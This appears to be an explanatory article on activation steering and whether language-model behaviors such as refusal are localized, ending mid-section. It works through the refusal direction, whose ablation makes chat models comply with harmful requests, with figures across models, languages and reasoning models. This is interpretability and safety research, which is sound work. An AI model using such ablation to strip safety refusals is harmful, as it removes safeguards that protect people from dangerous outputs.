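# What steering directions show about whether a model's behaviors are localized

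## How a direction steers a model, and what "localized" can mean

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it or changing the prompt. Researchers have used it to make models more or less truthful, flattering, toxic or cautious. The best-known case is refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that, for each of 13 open chat models, removing one direction from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones.

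An experiment in which one direction turns refusal on and off does not by itself show that refusal is stored in one place, though some behaviors may be. The direction could control refusal without containing it, just as a light switch controls a lamp without containing the light. To work out what steering results do support, we need some idea of what a direction is and more precise terms than "localized".

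### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and Qwen3-4B has 36. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) change this list. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary and John and should end with a name, heads carry the names forward to that point. The MLP works on one token at a time, using thousands of neurons that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a nonlinear function.

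Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. If x is a token's activation at the start of a layer, then

x̃ = x + (output of the attention heads)

next x = x̃ + (output of the MLP on x̃)

and so on up the stack, until a last step turns the sum into probabilities for the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer reads from it and writes to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

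Steering is possible because an experimenter can also add a vector to the residual stream, and later layers will read it as they read anything else in the sum. For the same reason, a direction is an odd thing to call a place. The stream has d dimensions, where d runs from hundreds to tens of thousands, and a direction is an arrow in that space, usually with some component along every coordinate. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that read and write it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special meaning. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written into the stream for every dimension it has. Many components can share a direction, and a single component can write along many directions.

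### Finding a direction, adding it, removing it

The usual way to find a steering direction is the difference-in-means. Run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, record the activations at a chosen layer and token position, average each set, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

Activation addition then adds a multiple of r while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

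The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along r. It uses the unit vector r̂, which is r divided by its own length:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx is a number that measures how far x extends along r̂. Multiplying it by r̂ gives a vector that we can subtract from x.

A two-dimensional example shows all three. Suppose two harmful requests give the activations (5, 3) and (3, 5), and two harmless ones give (2, 1) and (0, −1). The averages are (4, 4) and (1, 0), so r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmless request at (2, 1) extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along r̂. Adding r once moves it to (5, 5), which extends 7 units, further than either harmful request. Ablation instead subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which extends 0 units along r̂.

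Ablating the harmful request at (5, 3) gives (1.76, −1.32), whose component along r is also 0. After ablation, the two sets have the same average because their averages differed only along r, but the individual requests still differ from one another. In a real model, removing one dimension from a stream of 3,584 leaves 3,583, and ablation doesn't change whatever the model encodes in them.

Arditi and colleagues added r at one layer, at all token positions, but ablated r̂ at every layer and position so that no later component could write it back. An effective steering vector can also be much larger than the change that occurs naturally in the model's activations when it performs the same task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), two effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change, and vectors scaled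 down to natural size had almost no effect.

### Where steering came from

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, trace steering to arithmetic on word vectors in the early 2010s and to image generators in which a shift along one direction adds a smile to a face. By 2022 other researchers had extracted steering vectors from a frozen language model, but each vector required a separate optimization run. Turner and colleagues avoided this by taking the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adding a scaled version of it while the model processed other text. At the best layer, a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

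Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues named the wider program in *Representation Engineering* and outlined a philosophy for it. They distinguished between reading a concept such as honesty from a model's activations and controlling the concept through them, and they centered their analysis on representations rather than neurons and circuits. They doubted that anyone could fully explain a network in terms of circuits, partly because networks can keep working after whole layers are removed. Steering therefore comes from a tradition that deliberately set aside the question of which parts of a model produce its behavior.

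Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues described contrastive activation addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, posted in December 2023 and revised in 2024. They averaged each steering vector over a whole dataset of prompt pairs to reduce noise. The two prompts in a pair were the same multiple-choice question followed by different answer letters, so they differed by a single token. The researchers added the vector at every position after the user's prompt and tested seven behaviors in Llama 2 Chat. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept changes to oneself, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the answer matching the behavior an average probability of 0.57 unsteered, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Sycophancy scores barely changed on the same kind of test, and adding the vector lowered them from 0.63 to 0.60.

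Such unevenness is common. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) reported that many behaviors resist steering at any layer and strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) attributes the failures to cases where a single straight direction approximates the behavior poorly.

### Four meanings of "localized"

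Researchers also use the latents of a sparse autoencoder to study where a behavior is located. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. Each feature is called a latent and is inactive on most texts. An experimenter can set a latent to zero and observe what changes.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a given effect. As *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes, researchers usually test a candidate circuit by corrupting everything outside it, often more than 95% of the model's connections, and checking whether the model still shows the behavior.

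Calling a behavior "localized" can mean that it is under low-dimensional control, so that one or a few directions can turn it up or down. A thermostat gives this kind of control over a house's heating. Turning it up makes every room warmer, but the thermostat doesn't produce the heat, and turning it doesn't show what does.

A behavior has component localization when a small set of the model's heads, neurons or weights produces it, much as one boiler in the cellar can heat a whole house without an electric heater in each room.

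Completeness requires that nothing outside the identified part also produces the behavior. In a house heated by a boiler, a wood stove in the living room violates this requirement, because that room stays warm when the boiler is off.

The boiler may also supply the bath, so removing it to stop the heating also cuts off the hot water. In that case the boiler lacks selectivity, which means that the identified part carries little besides the behavior in question.

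Completeness and selectivity both depend on which part we name. If we ask what heats a house, "the whole house" is a complete answer but a useless one, because it includes everything unrelated to heating. A small heater that warms only the bathroom is selective but far from complete. A wood stove with no damper can be the only source of heat in a cabin with no dial to adjust the temperature.

### How the four come apart in real models

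Shih and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest example of two behaviors that can be controlled with similarly few directions but differ in how localized their mechanisms are. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on a puzzle in which the model reads a series of moves and writes down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped the model's internal record of that bit, left the written text unchanged, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the altered state. It mostly did in two versions of the puzzle with different rules. One direction was enough to produce this effect in the first version, and two were enough in the second. But cutting a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect in the first version, while no single component accounted for more than 24% in the second.

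Many attention heads can also write to a single direction. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models of three to four billion parameters pick up arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. The model records the class of each example sentence along one direction. About twenty heads write to that direction, and none accounts for more than 5% of the effect. Knocking out six of them did no more damage than knocking out six random heads from the same layers.

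Successful steering at a few chosen heads doesn't show that a behavior is localized there, because the same change might also work elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) made this point about edits in general. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried steering at chosen heads for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. Steering at 16 heads picked by a standard method worked much better than steering at random heads. But when they replaced the standard steering vectors with edits optimized for each location, random sets of 16 heads were often just as good in the model's written answers, so the original gap had come from weak edits. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, five each worked about as well as fine-tuning across the model.

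A narrow skill makes it easier to see how a behavior can be localized to certain components without having a control direction. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which uses about 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Finding such a small circuit doesn't guarantee that a fixed vector would turn the skill up or down, because what the last heads write depends on which names the sentence contains.

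The same paper gives completeness its sharpest form. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running in parallel, whose results it joins by a logical OR. Either circuit is enough. A researcher who finds C₁ can show that it reproduces the behavior perfectly and will still have missed half the mechanism. To catch this, they remove the same set of parts K from the candidate circuit C and from the full model M, and compare the average scores F of what is left:

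|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

The gap should be small for every choice of K. In the imaginary model, the gap is large when K = C₁, because the candidate has nothing left and fails while the model still works using C₂. The real circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance and passed the test for randomly chosen K, but a search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, compared with the intact model's score of 3.56. Completeness is the hardest of the four properties to establish because nobody can check every K.

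A direction can steer a behavior that isn't localized to it. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), adding a direction associated with pain made models produce expressions of distress, but after it was removed, 24 of 25 models responded to unpleasant scenarios much as before. The removal did reduce the activations' component along the direction to zero. Either something else in the models also carries the response, or the models never relied on that direction in ordinary use and react to it only when it is added. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, but under both, the direction can steer the behavior without fully explaining it.

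Selectivity has to be measured separately, on tasks that the intervention should not affect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for a given language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks in other domains, such as formal and social reasoning, by less than 0.5%. Those neurons are highly selective for language, but they are far from all the model uses for language, since much of its language performance survived without them.

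Latents allow a finer check. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets to zero the latents suspected of marking ungrammatical sentences. It counts them as doing so only if this changes how the model treats ungrammatical sentences but not how it treats grammatical ones. As a control, it zeroes an equal number of randomly chosen latents.

### Why deletion asks for more than control

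For some purposes, a direction that controls the behavior is enough. A developer who wants a less flattering assistant can subtract a vector every time the model runs, without needing to know what produces the flattery. Deleting a disposition requires finding every part of the model that produces it, because the disposition survives in any part that is missed and may come back. Other abilities are also lost if they depend on the deleted parts.

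In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) distinguish a model that lacks the mechanism for a task from one that merely performs badly at it. On their reading of the literature, most attempts to remove an ability only make the model perform badly. A little further training restores the ability, and even models with the apparently relevant parts cut out relearn it quickly. They suspect this is because it is very hard to find the exact sub-network for a task after training. They instead choose the location in advance, by controlling which parts of the network learn from which data.

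In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version. In one experiment, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for the material they meant to delete. Text labeled as that material updated only the reserved part. For some of the remaining text, they switched off the reserved part so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

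They then measured completeness and selectivity, which steering experiments often leave out. To assess completeness, they estimated how much of the target knowledge leaked into the rest of the network, and found that the leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. They also deleted biology from a larger model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it on biology text. It needed 92 million tokens to get back to the baseline, as many as a model whose training data had excluded biology and neighboring subjects from the start. A model that had "forgotten" biology through ordinary fine-tuning needed 13 million. The effect on selectivity was modest, with general knowledge taking about 6% more computation to learn.

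## The experiment that found a single refusal direction

The simplest interpretation of a steering result is that the behavior is located in the direction that controls it. Refusal offers the best evidence for this interpretation, because Arditi and colleagues tested both removing and adding the direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from the open Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Seven had learned to refuse through preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between answers, and the other six through ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

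### Choosing one direction from many

For each model, the researchers recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They used only the few tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply, where the model has processed the whole request but hasn't generated anything yet. For every layer and token position, they computed the difference between the mean activations on the harmful and harmless sets. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

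To compare the candidates cheaply, they used the first token of the reply. Each model tends to open its refusals in the same way, for example with the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability that the model gives to such openings, the refusal metric is

log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is 0 when P is one half, positive when a refusal is more likely than not, and negative when it is less likely. The researchers measured it on 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions held out from the first sets. They discarded a candidate if adding it failed to raise the average metric on harmless instructions above 0, or if ablating it noticeably changed the model's next-token probabilities on those instructions. They also discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block particular words. From the rest, they chose the one whose ablation lowered the metric most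 on harmful instructions.

The chosen vectors came from different depths, such as layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. The vector for Llama-3 70B barely qualified. Adding it gave average log-odds of refusal of 0.126 on harmless instructions, close to even odds, compared with 7.681 for Llama-3 8B.

Part of this result follows from how the vector was selected. A vector that failed either test on the validation instructions, or had large side effects on harmless requests, could not have been chosen as "the refusal direction". The chosen vector's success on both tests with new requests shows that its effect generalizes to them. It doesn't show that the difference between harmful and harmless activations controls refusal in general, because the rejected candidates were differences of the same kind. Still, the search could have failed, and it found a working vector in all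 13 models.

### Adding at one layer, removing at every layer

The main tests used 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests, but ablating the direction made them answer most of them. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

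After ablation, Llama-3 8B could still repeat one of its own refusal sentences in full when the researchers asked it to, so ablation had not simply stopped the model from producing those words. They concluded that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal.

One half of that claim rests on adding the direction at a single layer, and the other on ablating it at every layer. Arditi and colleagues show that ablating at every layer is equivalent to preventing every component in the model from writing along the direction. The addition test therefore identifies a layer from which refusal can be triggered, but the ablation test shows only that refusal requires the direction somewhere between the model's first and last layers. Any number of components might be writing to it.

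The experiment is strong evidence that refusal can be controlled through a low-dimensional subspace of the model's activations, but little evidence about whether refusal is localized in particular components. In the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, the researchers identified the eight attention heads that write most strongly to the direction, but they did not test whether those heads could produce refusal without the others.

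### The refusal that remained in Llama 2

A further test on 159 harmful requests compared ablation with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. With the direction ablated, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt and 22.6% with its default one. Adding the system prompt lowered the rate from 62.9% to 4.4% in Llama-2 70B, but only from 79.2% to 78.0% in Qwen 72B.

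Differences between the default prompts don't seem to fully explain this result. Llama 2's prompt dwells on safety, while Qwen's only tells the model that it is a helpful assistant, but Qwen 7B still gave harmful answers to 75.5% of the requests under Llama 2's prompt. The researchers then tried 12 different system prompts on both 7-billion-parameter models. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to an average of 30.0% of the requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 models may respond more to system-level instructions.

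In both families, the ablation had set the activations' component along the direction to zero throughout the model. With its system prompt, Llama-2 70B still withheld a harmful answer more than 95% of the time. Some of those replies may have been evasive or useless rather than outright refusals, but something other than the direction was very likely also producing the behavior. The direction may have missed it because the researchers extracted each direction from conversations without a system prompt, so the averages couldn't include whatever a system prompt adds. For Llama 2, then, the direction fails the test of completeness, and the claim that it is necessary holds only in some settings.

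### What the direction might stand for

Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof, said their method of extracting the direction was probably not the best one, and warned that the result might not hold in larger or proprietary models. They also said they didn't know what the direction means. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing it, but the direction itself could represent "harm", "danger", or something without a simple name.

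The direction may represent harm rather than refusal. The model refuses most of the harmful instructions and answers most of the harmless ones, so subtracting one average from the other mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse. If the direction represents harm, ablating it would stop refusals by keeping the model from recognizing harm, while leaving its mechanism for refusing intact.

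A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still comply with it. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied three models in 18 languages. In languages with moderately little training data, such as Hindi and Swahili, a linear classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the models' activations, but the models often complied with the harmful ones. They argue that the models represent the harm, but the activations don't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. They build on work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who had found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

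### Refusal before safety training

Arditi and colleagues also looked for the refusal direction in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as chat assistants. They took the direction from four chat models and measured it in the matching base models. It appeared about as strongly there, with high values on harmful instructions and low values on harmless ones. They assumed that base models don't refuse, and inferred that safety training had connected refusal to a representation the models already had. On that assumption, "harm" would be a more natural name for the direction than "refusal".

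The assumption that base models don't refuse turned out to be wrong. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, which refused 48% of them on average. The corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were refusing selectively. Because base models already refuse, finding the direction in them is no longer evidence that it represents harm rather than refusal.

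Kissane and colleagues also applied refusal directions from the chat models to the base models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the direction raised refusals and ablating it almost eliminated them, just as in the chat versions. A single direction can therefore control refusal even in models that have had no official safety training, which suggests that safety training strengthened a mechanism that was already present.

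The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was different. Adding a refusal direction made the base model refuse more, but ablating one did not stop it from refusing. Its refusals also differed in that they were often statements that it did not understand the request or did not know how to help, which the researchers called "incompetent refusal". In this model, the direction appears to be sufficient for refusal but not necessary.

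Of the three models, only LLaMA 1 was trained on data from before the release of ChatGPT, so the other two might have picked up refusals from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's training data had been filtered for unsafe material, and that the training data of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. The term "base model" may therefore not be quite accurate for these models. In a follow-up check, Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format and all of them after a description of a helpful, polite assistant, although many of those refusals were of the incompetent kind. One commenter suggested that base models refuse because they predict what the character in the text would do, and assistants often refuse harmful requests.

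### Other languages and newer models

The refusal direction found in English also works in other languages, which suggests that it doesn't merely track English wording. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the instructions into 13 languages and repeated the experiment on models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi families. Ablating the English direction sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages. Ablating directions extracted from German, Chinese or Thai brought compliance close to 90% or higher in every language in which the model normally refuses. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel. This is good evidence that a single direction controls refusal across a wide range of inputs, but it doesn't show which components write to that direction.

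The control weakens where the models rarely refuse in the first place. Wang and colleagues had included one such language, Yoruba, and Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Compliance that starts at 88% can't rise much, so Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room each ablation used up:

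Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A score of 1 means ablation removed all remaining refusal, and 0 means it had no effect. The English and Belarusian directions scored between 0.56 and 1 on most languages. The Bashkir direction scored −1.30 on Bashkir because removing it lowered compliance from about 88% to 72%. The Tajik direction scored 0 on Tajik. Subtracting averages can hardly isolate refusal when the model answers most of the requests in the "harmful" set.

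The effect of adding the English vector also varied by language. It cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Even within one model, a direction can be sufficient for refusal in one language but only partly effective in another.

Two studies from late 2026 repeated the basic result on newer models and tested other senses of "localized". In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, Mistral Small 3.2, Phi-4-Mini and Gemma 2 2B. They removed the direction from the outputs of selected components instead of from the whole residual stream, counting all the attention heads of a layer as one component and its MLP as another. In Qwen3-4B, removing it from 11 of the 39 components that feed the chosen layer was enough to reproduce 91% of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, it took 13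 of 27 components to reproduce 88%.

That is some evidence of component localization, since more than half of the components were dispensable. But between a quarter and a half of everything upstream is still a large part of the model compared with the 26 attention heads that complete the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Siu and colleagues then left the selected components alone and removed the direction only from the rest. This had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi, but Mistral still gave harmful answers to 17.8% of requests and Qwen3-4B to 34.6%, so the selected set is incomplete in those two models.

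In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) extracted the direction again in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They report that removing it left the models' answers to multiple-choice questions essentially unchanged, and conclude that it carries a safety signal rather than the content of the answer. This is only weak evidence of selectivity, because in Llama-3.1-8B the activations on those questions had a cosine similarity of about 0.035 with the direction, so only about 3.5% of their length lay along it. Removing so little would be unlikely to change an answer whatever the direction represents. The Qwen3-8B measurements were too noisy to add much.

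### Models that reason before they answer

The original 13 models had to begin their replies straight after reading the request. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, and whether it refuses could be settled at any point in that chain. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four such models. Each model wrote five chains of thought per request and five answers per chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed much more than answers that followed different chains, so whether a model refused was not fully determined before it started to reason.

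Ablating a refusal direction increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in the 2024 experiment, and it also impaired the models' other abilities more. The researchers scored answers from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for full compliance, on 24 requests that the unaltered models always refused. After ablation, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B averaged between 0.50 and 0.60. A reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.29 when the direction was extracted from the tokens just after the request, as in the 2024 study, and 0.89 when it was extracted from the chain of thought.

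Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the role of the activations from that of the written chain of thought in the same Llama model. They steered against the refusal direction on 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. Steering reversed 39% of the refusals when they kept the original chain of thought in place and 70% when they deleted it, so the written reasoning had helped maintain the refusal despite the change in activations. When the model wrote a new chain under steering, 94% of the refusals were reversed.

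The researchers then switched the steering off and gave the model the chains of thought it had written under steering. The text alone reversed 48% of the refusals. In this model, steering along one direction gives nearly full control over refusal if applied while the model is reasoning. By the time the model answers, part of the refusal is in the words it has already written, and changing the activations then doesn't change those words.

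## What adding or removing a direction can prove

It is tempting to infer from the refusal experiments that a small part of the model produces refusal. That inference takes several steps:

1. Adding a direction to the activations produces the behavior.
2. If adding a direction produces the behavior, the model normally uses that direction to produce it.
3. If the model normally uses the direction, it has no other way to produce the behavior.
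4. If the model has no other way to produce the behavior, a small set of components produces it.

An experiment can establish premise 1 directly. The other three are assumptions, and each is false in some very small network. The examples below cover premise 4, then premise 3, then premise 2.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as sufficient for a behavior if the behavior occurs when only that component is active. Adding a direction is a weaker test of sufficiency, because the rest of the model stays active and may do much of the computation that produces the behavior.

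### Fifty detectors and one direction

Suppose a model has fifty detectors, each of which responds to a different sign that a request is harmful. Each detector adds 0.1 to the activation along r̂ when it detects its sign, and the model refuses if the total reaches 2. A harmful request sets off 30 detectors, for a total of 3, so the model refuses. A harmless request sets off 5, for a total of 0.5, so the model answers.

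Adding 2 units along r̂ raises the harmless request's total to 2.5, and the model refuses it. Ablating r̂ sets the total to 0 for every request, and the model never refuses. The direction is therefore sufficient for refusal, and also necessary, because this network can't produce a refusal any other way. Yet harm detection is spread across fifty detectors. If we switch off one of the 30 active detectors, the total is still 2.9 and the model still refuses. We would have to switch off 11 of them to stop the refusal.

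This direction is a bottleneck that everything leading to the behavior has to pass through. A bottleneck makes premises 1 to 3 true no matter how many components feed into it. Similarly, in the puzzle where two directions held the hidden bit, Shih and colleagues found that even a set of four connections between components accounted for only 68.7% of the effect.

### Two routes to the same refusal

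Now suppose that the model refuses if x₁ ≥ 1 or x₂ ≥ 1. The model answers a harmless request at (0, 0). Adding (1, 0) moves the request to (1, 0), and the model refuses, so the first direction is sufficient for refusal. Ablating that direction moves a harmful request from (2, 0) to (0, 0) and stops the refusal. But a harmful request at (2, 2) moves to (0, 2), and the model still refuses. The model normally uses the first direction, but it can also refuse using the second, so premise 3 is false.

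Researchers may miss that x₂ also causes refusals, depending on which requests they test. If x₂ is high for 20 of 100 harmful requests, ablation stops 80 refusals and leaves 20. But if x₂ rises only in a setting the researchers didn't test, ablation appears to stop every refusal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats ablation as evidence of necessity only for the distribution of inputs in the experiment.

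A difference-in-means direction can hide the second route. If every harmful request in the sample lies at (2, 2) and every harmless one at (0, 0), then r = (2, 2). Ablating r moves the harmful requests to (0, 0), so refusal appears to depend on a single mechanism. But the same ablation moves a new request at (2, 0) to (1, −1), and the model still refuses it because x₁ is 1.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) generalizes this case by constructing pairs of inputs for which changing any one of several parts switches the output, but removing any one of them does not. For the same reason, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successfully patching a model, by overwriting part of an activation, identifies a way to control the behavior but doesn't identify a unique mechanism behind it. Refusal may also work through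 several mechanisms, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that multiple refusal components remain after ablation.

### A direction the model never uses

A third network refuses when x₁ + 5x₂ ≥ 2, and x₂ is 0 on every text it ever reads. A harmful request gives (3, 0), so the network refuses. Adding (0, 1) to a harmless request at (0, 0) brings the sum to 5, so the network refuses that too. The second direction is sufficient for refusal even though the network has never used it, so premise 2 is false.

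Ablation reveals the mistake here because x₂ is already 0, so removing it changes nothing. The pain direction may be an example of this, since removing it made little difference.

Some unused directions pass the ablation test as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called the result an "interpretability illusion". They studied a form of patching that runs a model on two inputs, A and B, and measures how far each activation extends along a unit vector v. If these lengths are p_A and p_B, the patch gives B's activation the length that A's had:

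x_B′ = x_B + (p_A − p_B)v

This is activation addition with a separate strength for each pair of inputs.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. From an input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). It multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is x. The first hidden value is causally disconnected, because its weight is 0 and changing it cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but changing it would affect the output. Only the third carries the input to the output.

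We can combine the disconnected and dormant directions into v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by 4/√2 along v. The patch therefore adds (2, 2, 0) and produces (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, even though the third value is still 1. The difference along v came from the disconnected value, and the patch used it to change the dormant value from 0 to 2.

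Ablating v from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Ablating v also brings the output to 0 for every other input. So by the usual tests, v is both sufficient and necessary for a signal that normally reaches the output through a different direction.

A difference-in-means vector is less vulnerable to this problem. Subtracting (1, 0, 1) from (5, 0, 5) gives (4, 0, 4), which has no dormant part, because a value that never changes has the same average in both sets. In a real model, though, a direction may be only nearly dormant. If the averages differ by 0.02 along that direction, adding 50 times the vector shifts the activation by 1 along it.

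### The argument over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. To pick the right name, the model keeps track of which name came first. The researchers used an optimization method called distributed alignment search to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that would reverse this information when they patched it. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the model's output.

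Patching along the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. With the disconnected part of the direction taken out, the patch removed only 13.5%. Patching the layer's entire activation instead strengthened the preference by 8%. An effective direction could be found even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, which suggests that the direction depended little on what the layer had learned.

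Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed the search method, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regarded the findings as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. They also argued that the test would reject good explanations. In the copying network, (0, 0, 1) is the direction that carries the input to the output, but it too has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), whose effects on the output cancel. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

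That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, it moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but here it reduces it. Even so, the test can't tell the good direction from the bad one in a network with one output, because the remainder of the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way and also gives 5.

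Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this small network, because rotating the hidden values makes the suspect direction the genuine one. They argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, that appear to have different functions. So the disagreement is partly about whether components are the right units of explanation.

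Wu and colleagues also thought the experimental evidence was weak. The patch in GPT-2 small changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. A drop in log-odds can look large without affecting the answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about half, but the model still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter without changing the answer on its own, because several components usually contribute to the same signal.

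The result of the whole-layer patch is harder to dismiss. If the MLP passed on the order of the names, replacing its whole activation should have weakened the model's preference, unless different parts of the layer cancel out. Makelov and colleagues thought this unlikely. Their theory predicts a direction like this one in nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if useful signals happened to cancel in all of them.

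### What it means to remove a direction

Directional ablation sets the activation's component along r̂ to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average, m, instead:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + m r̂

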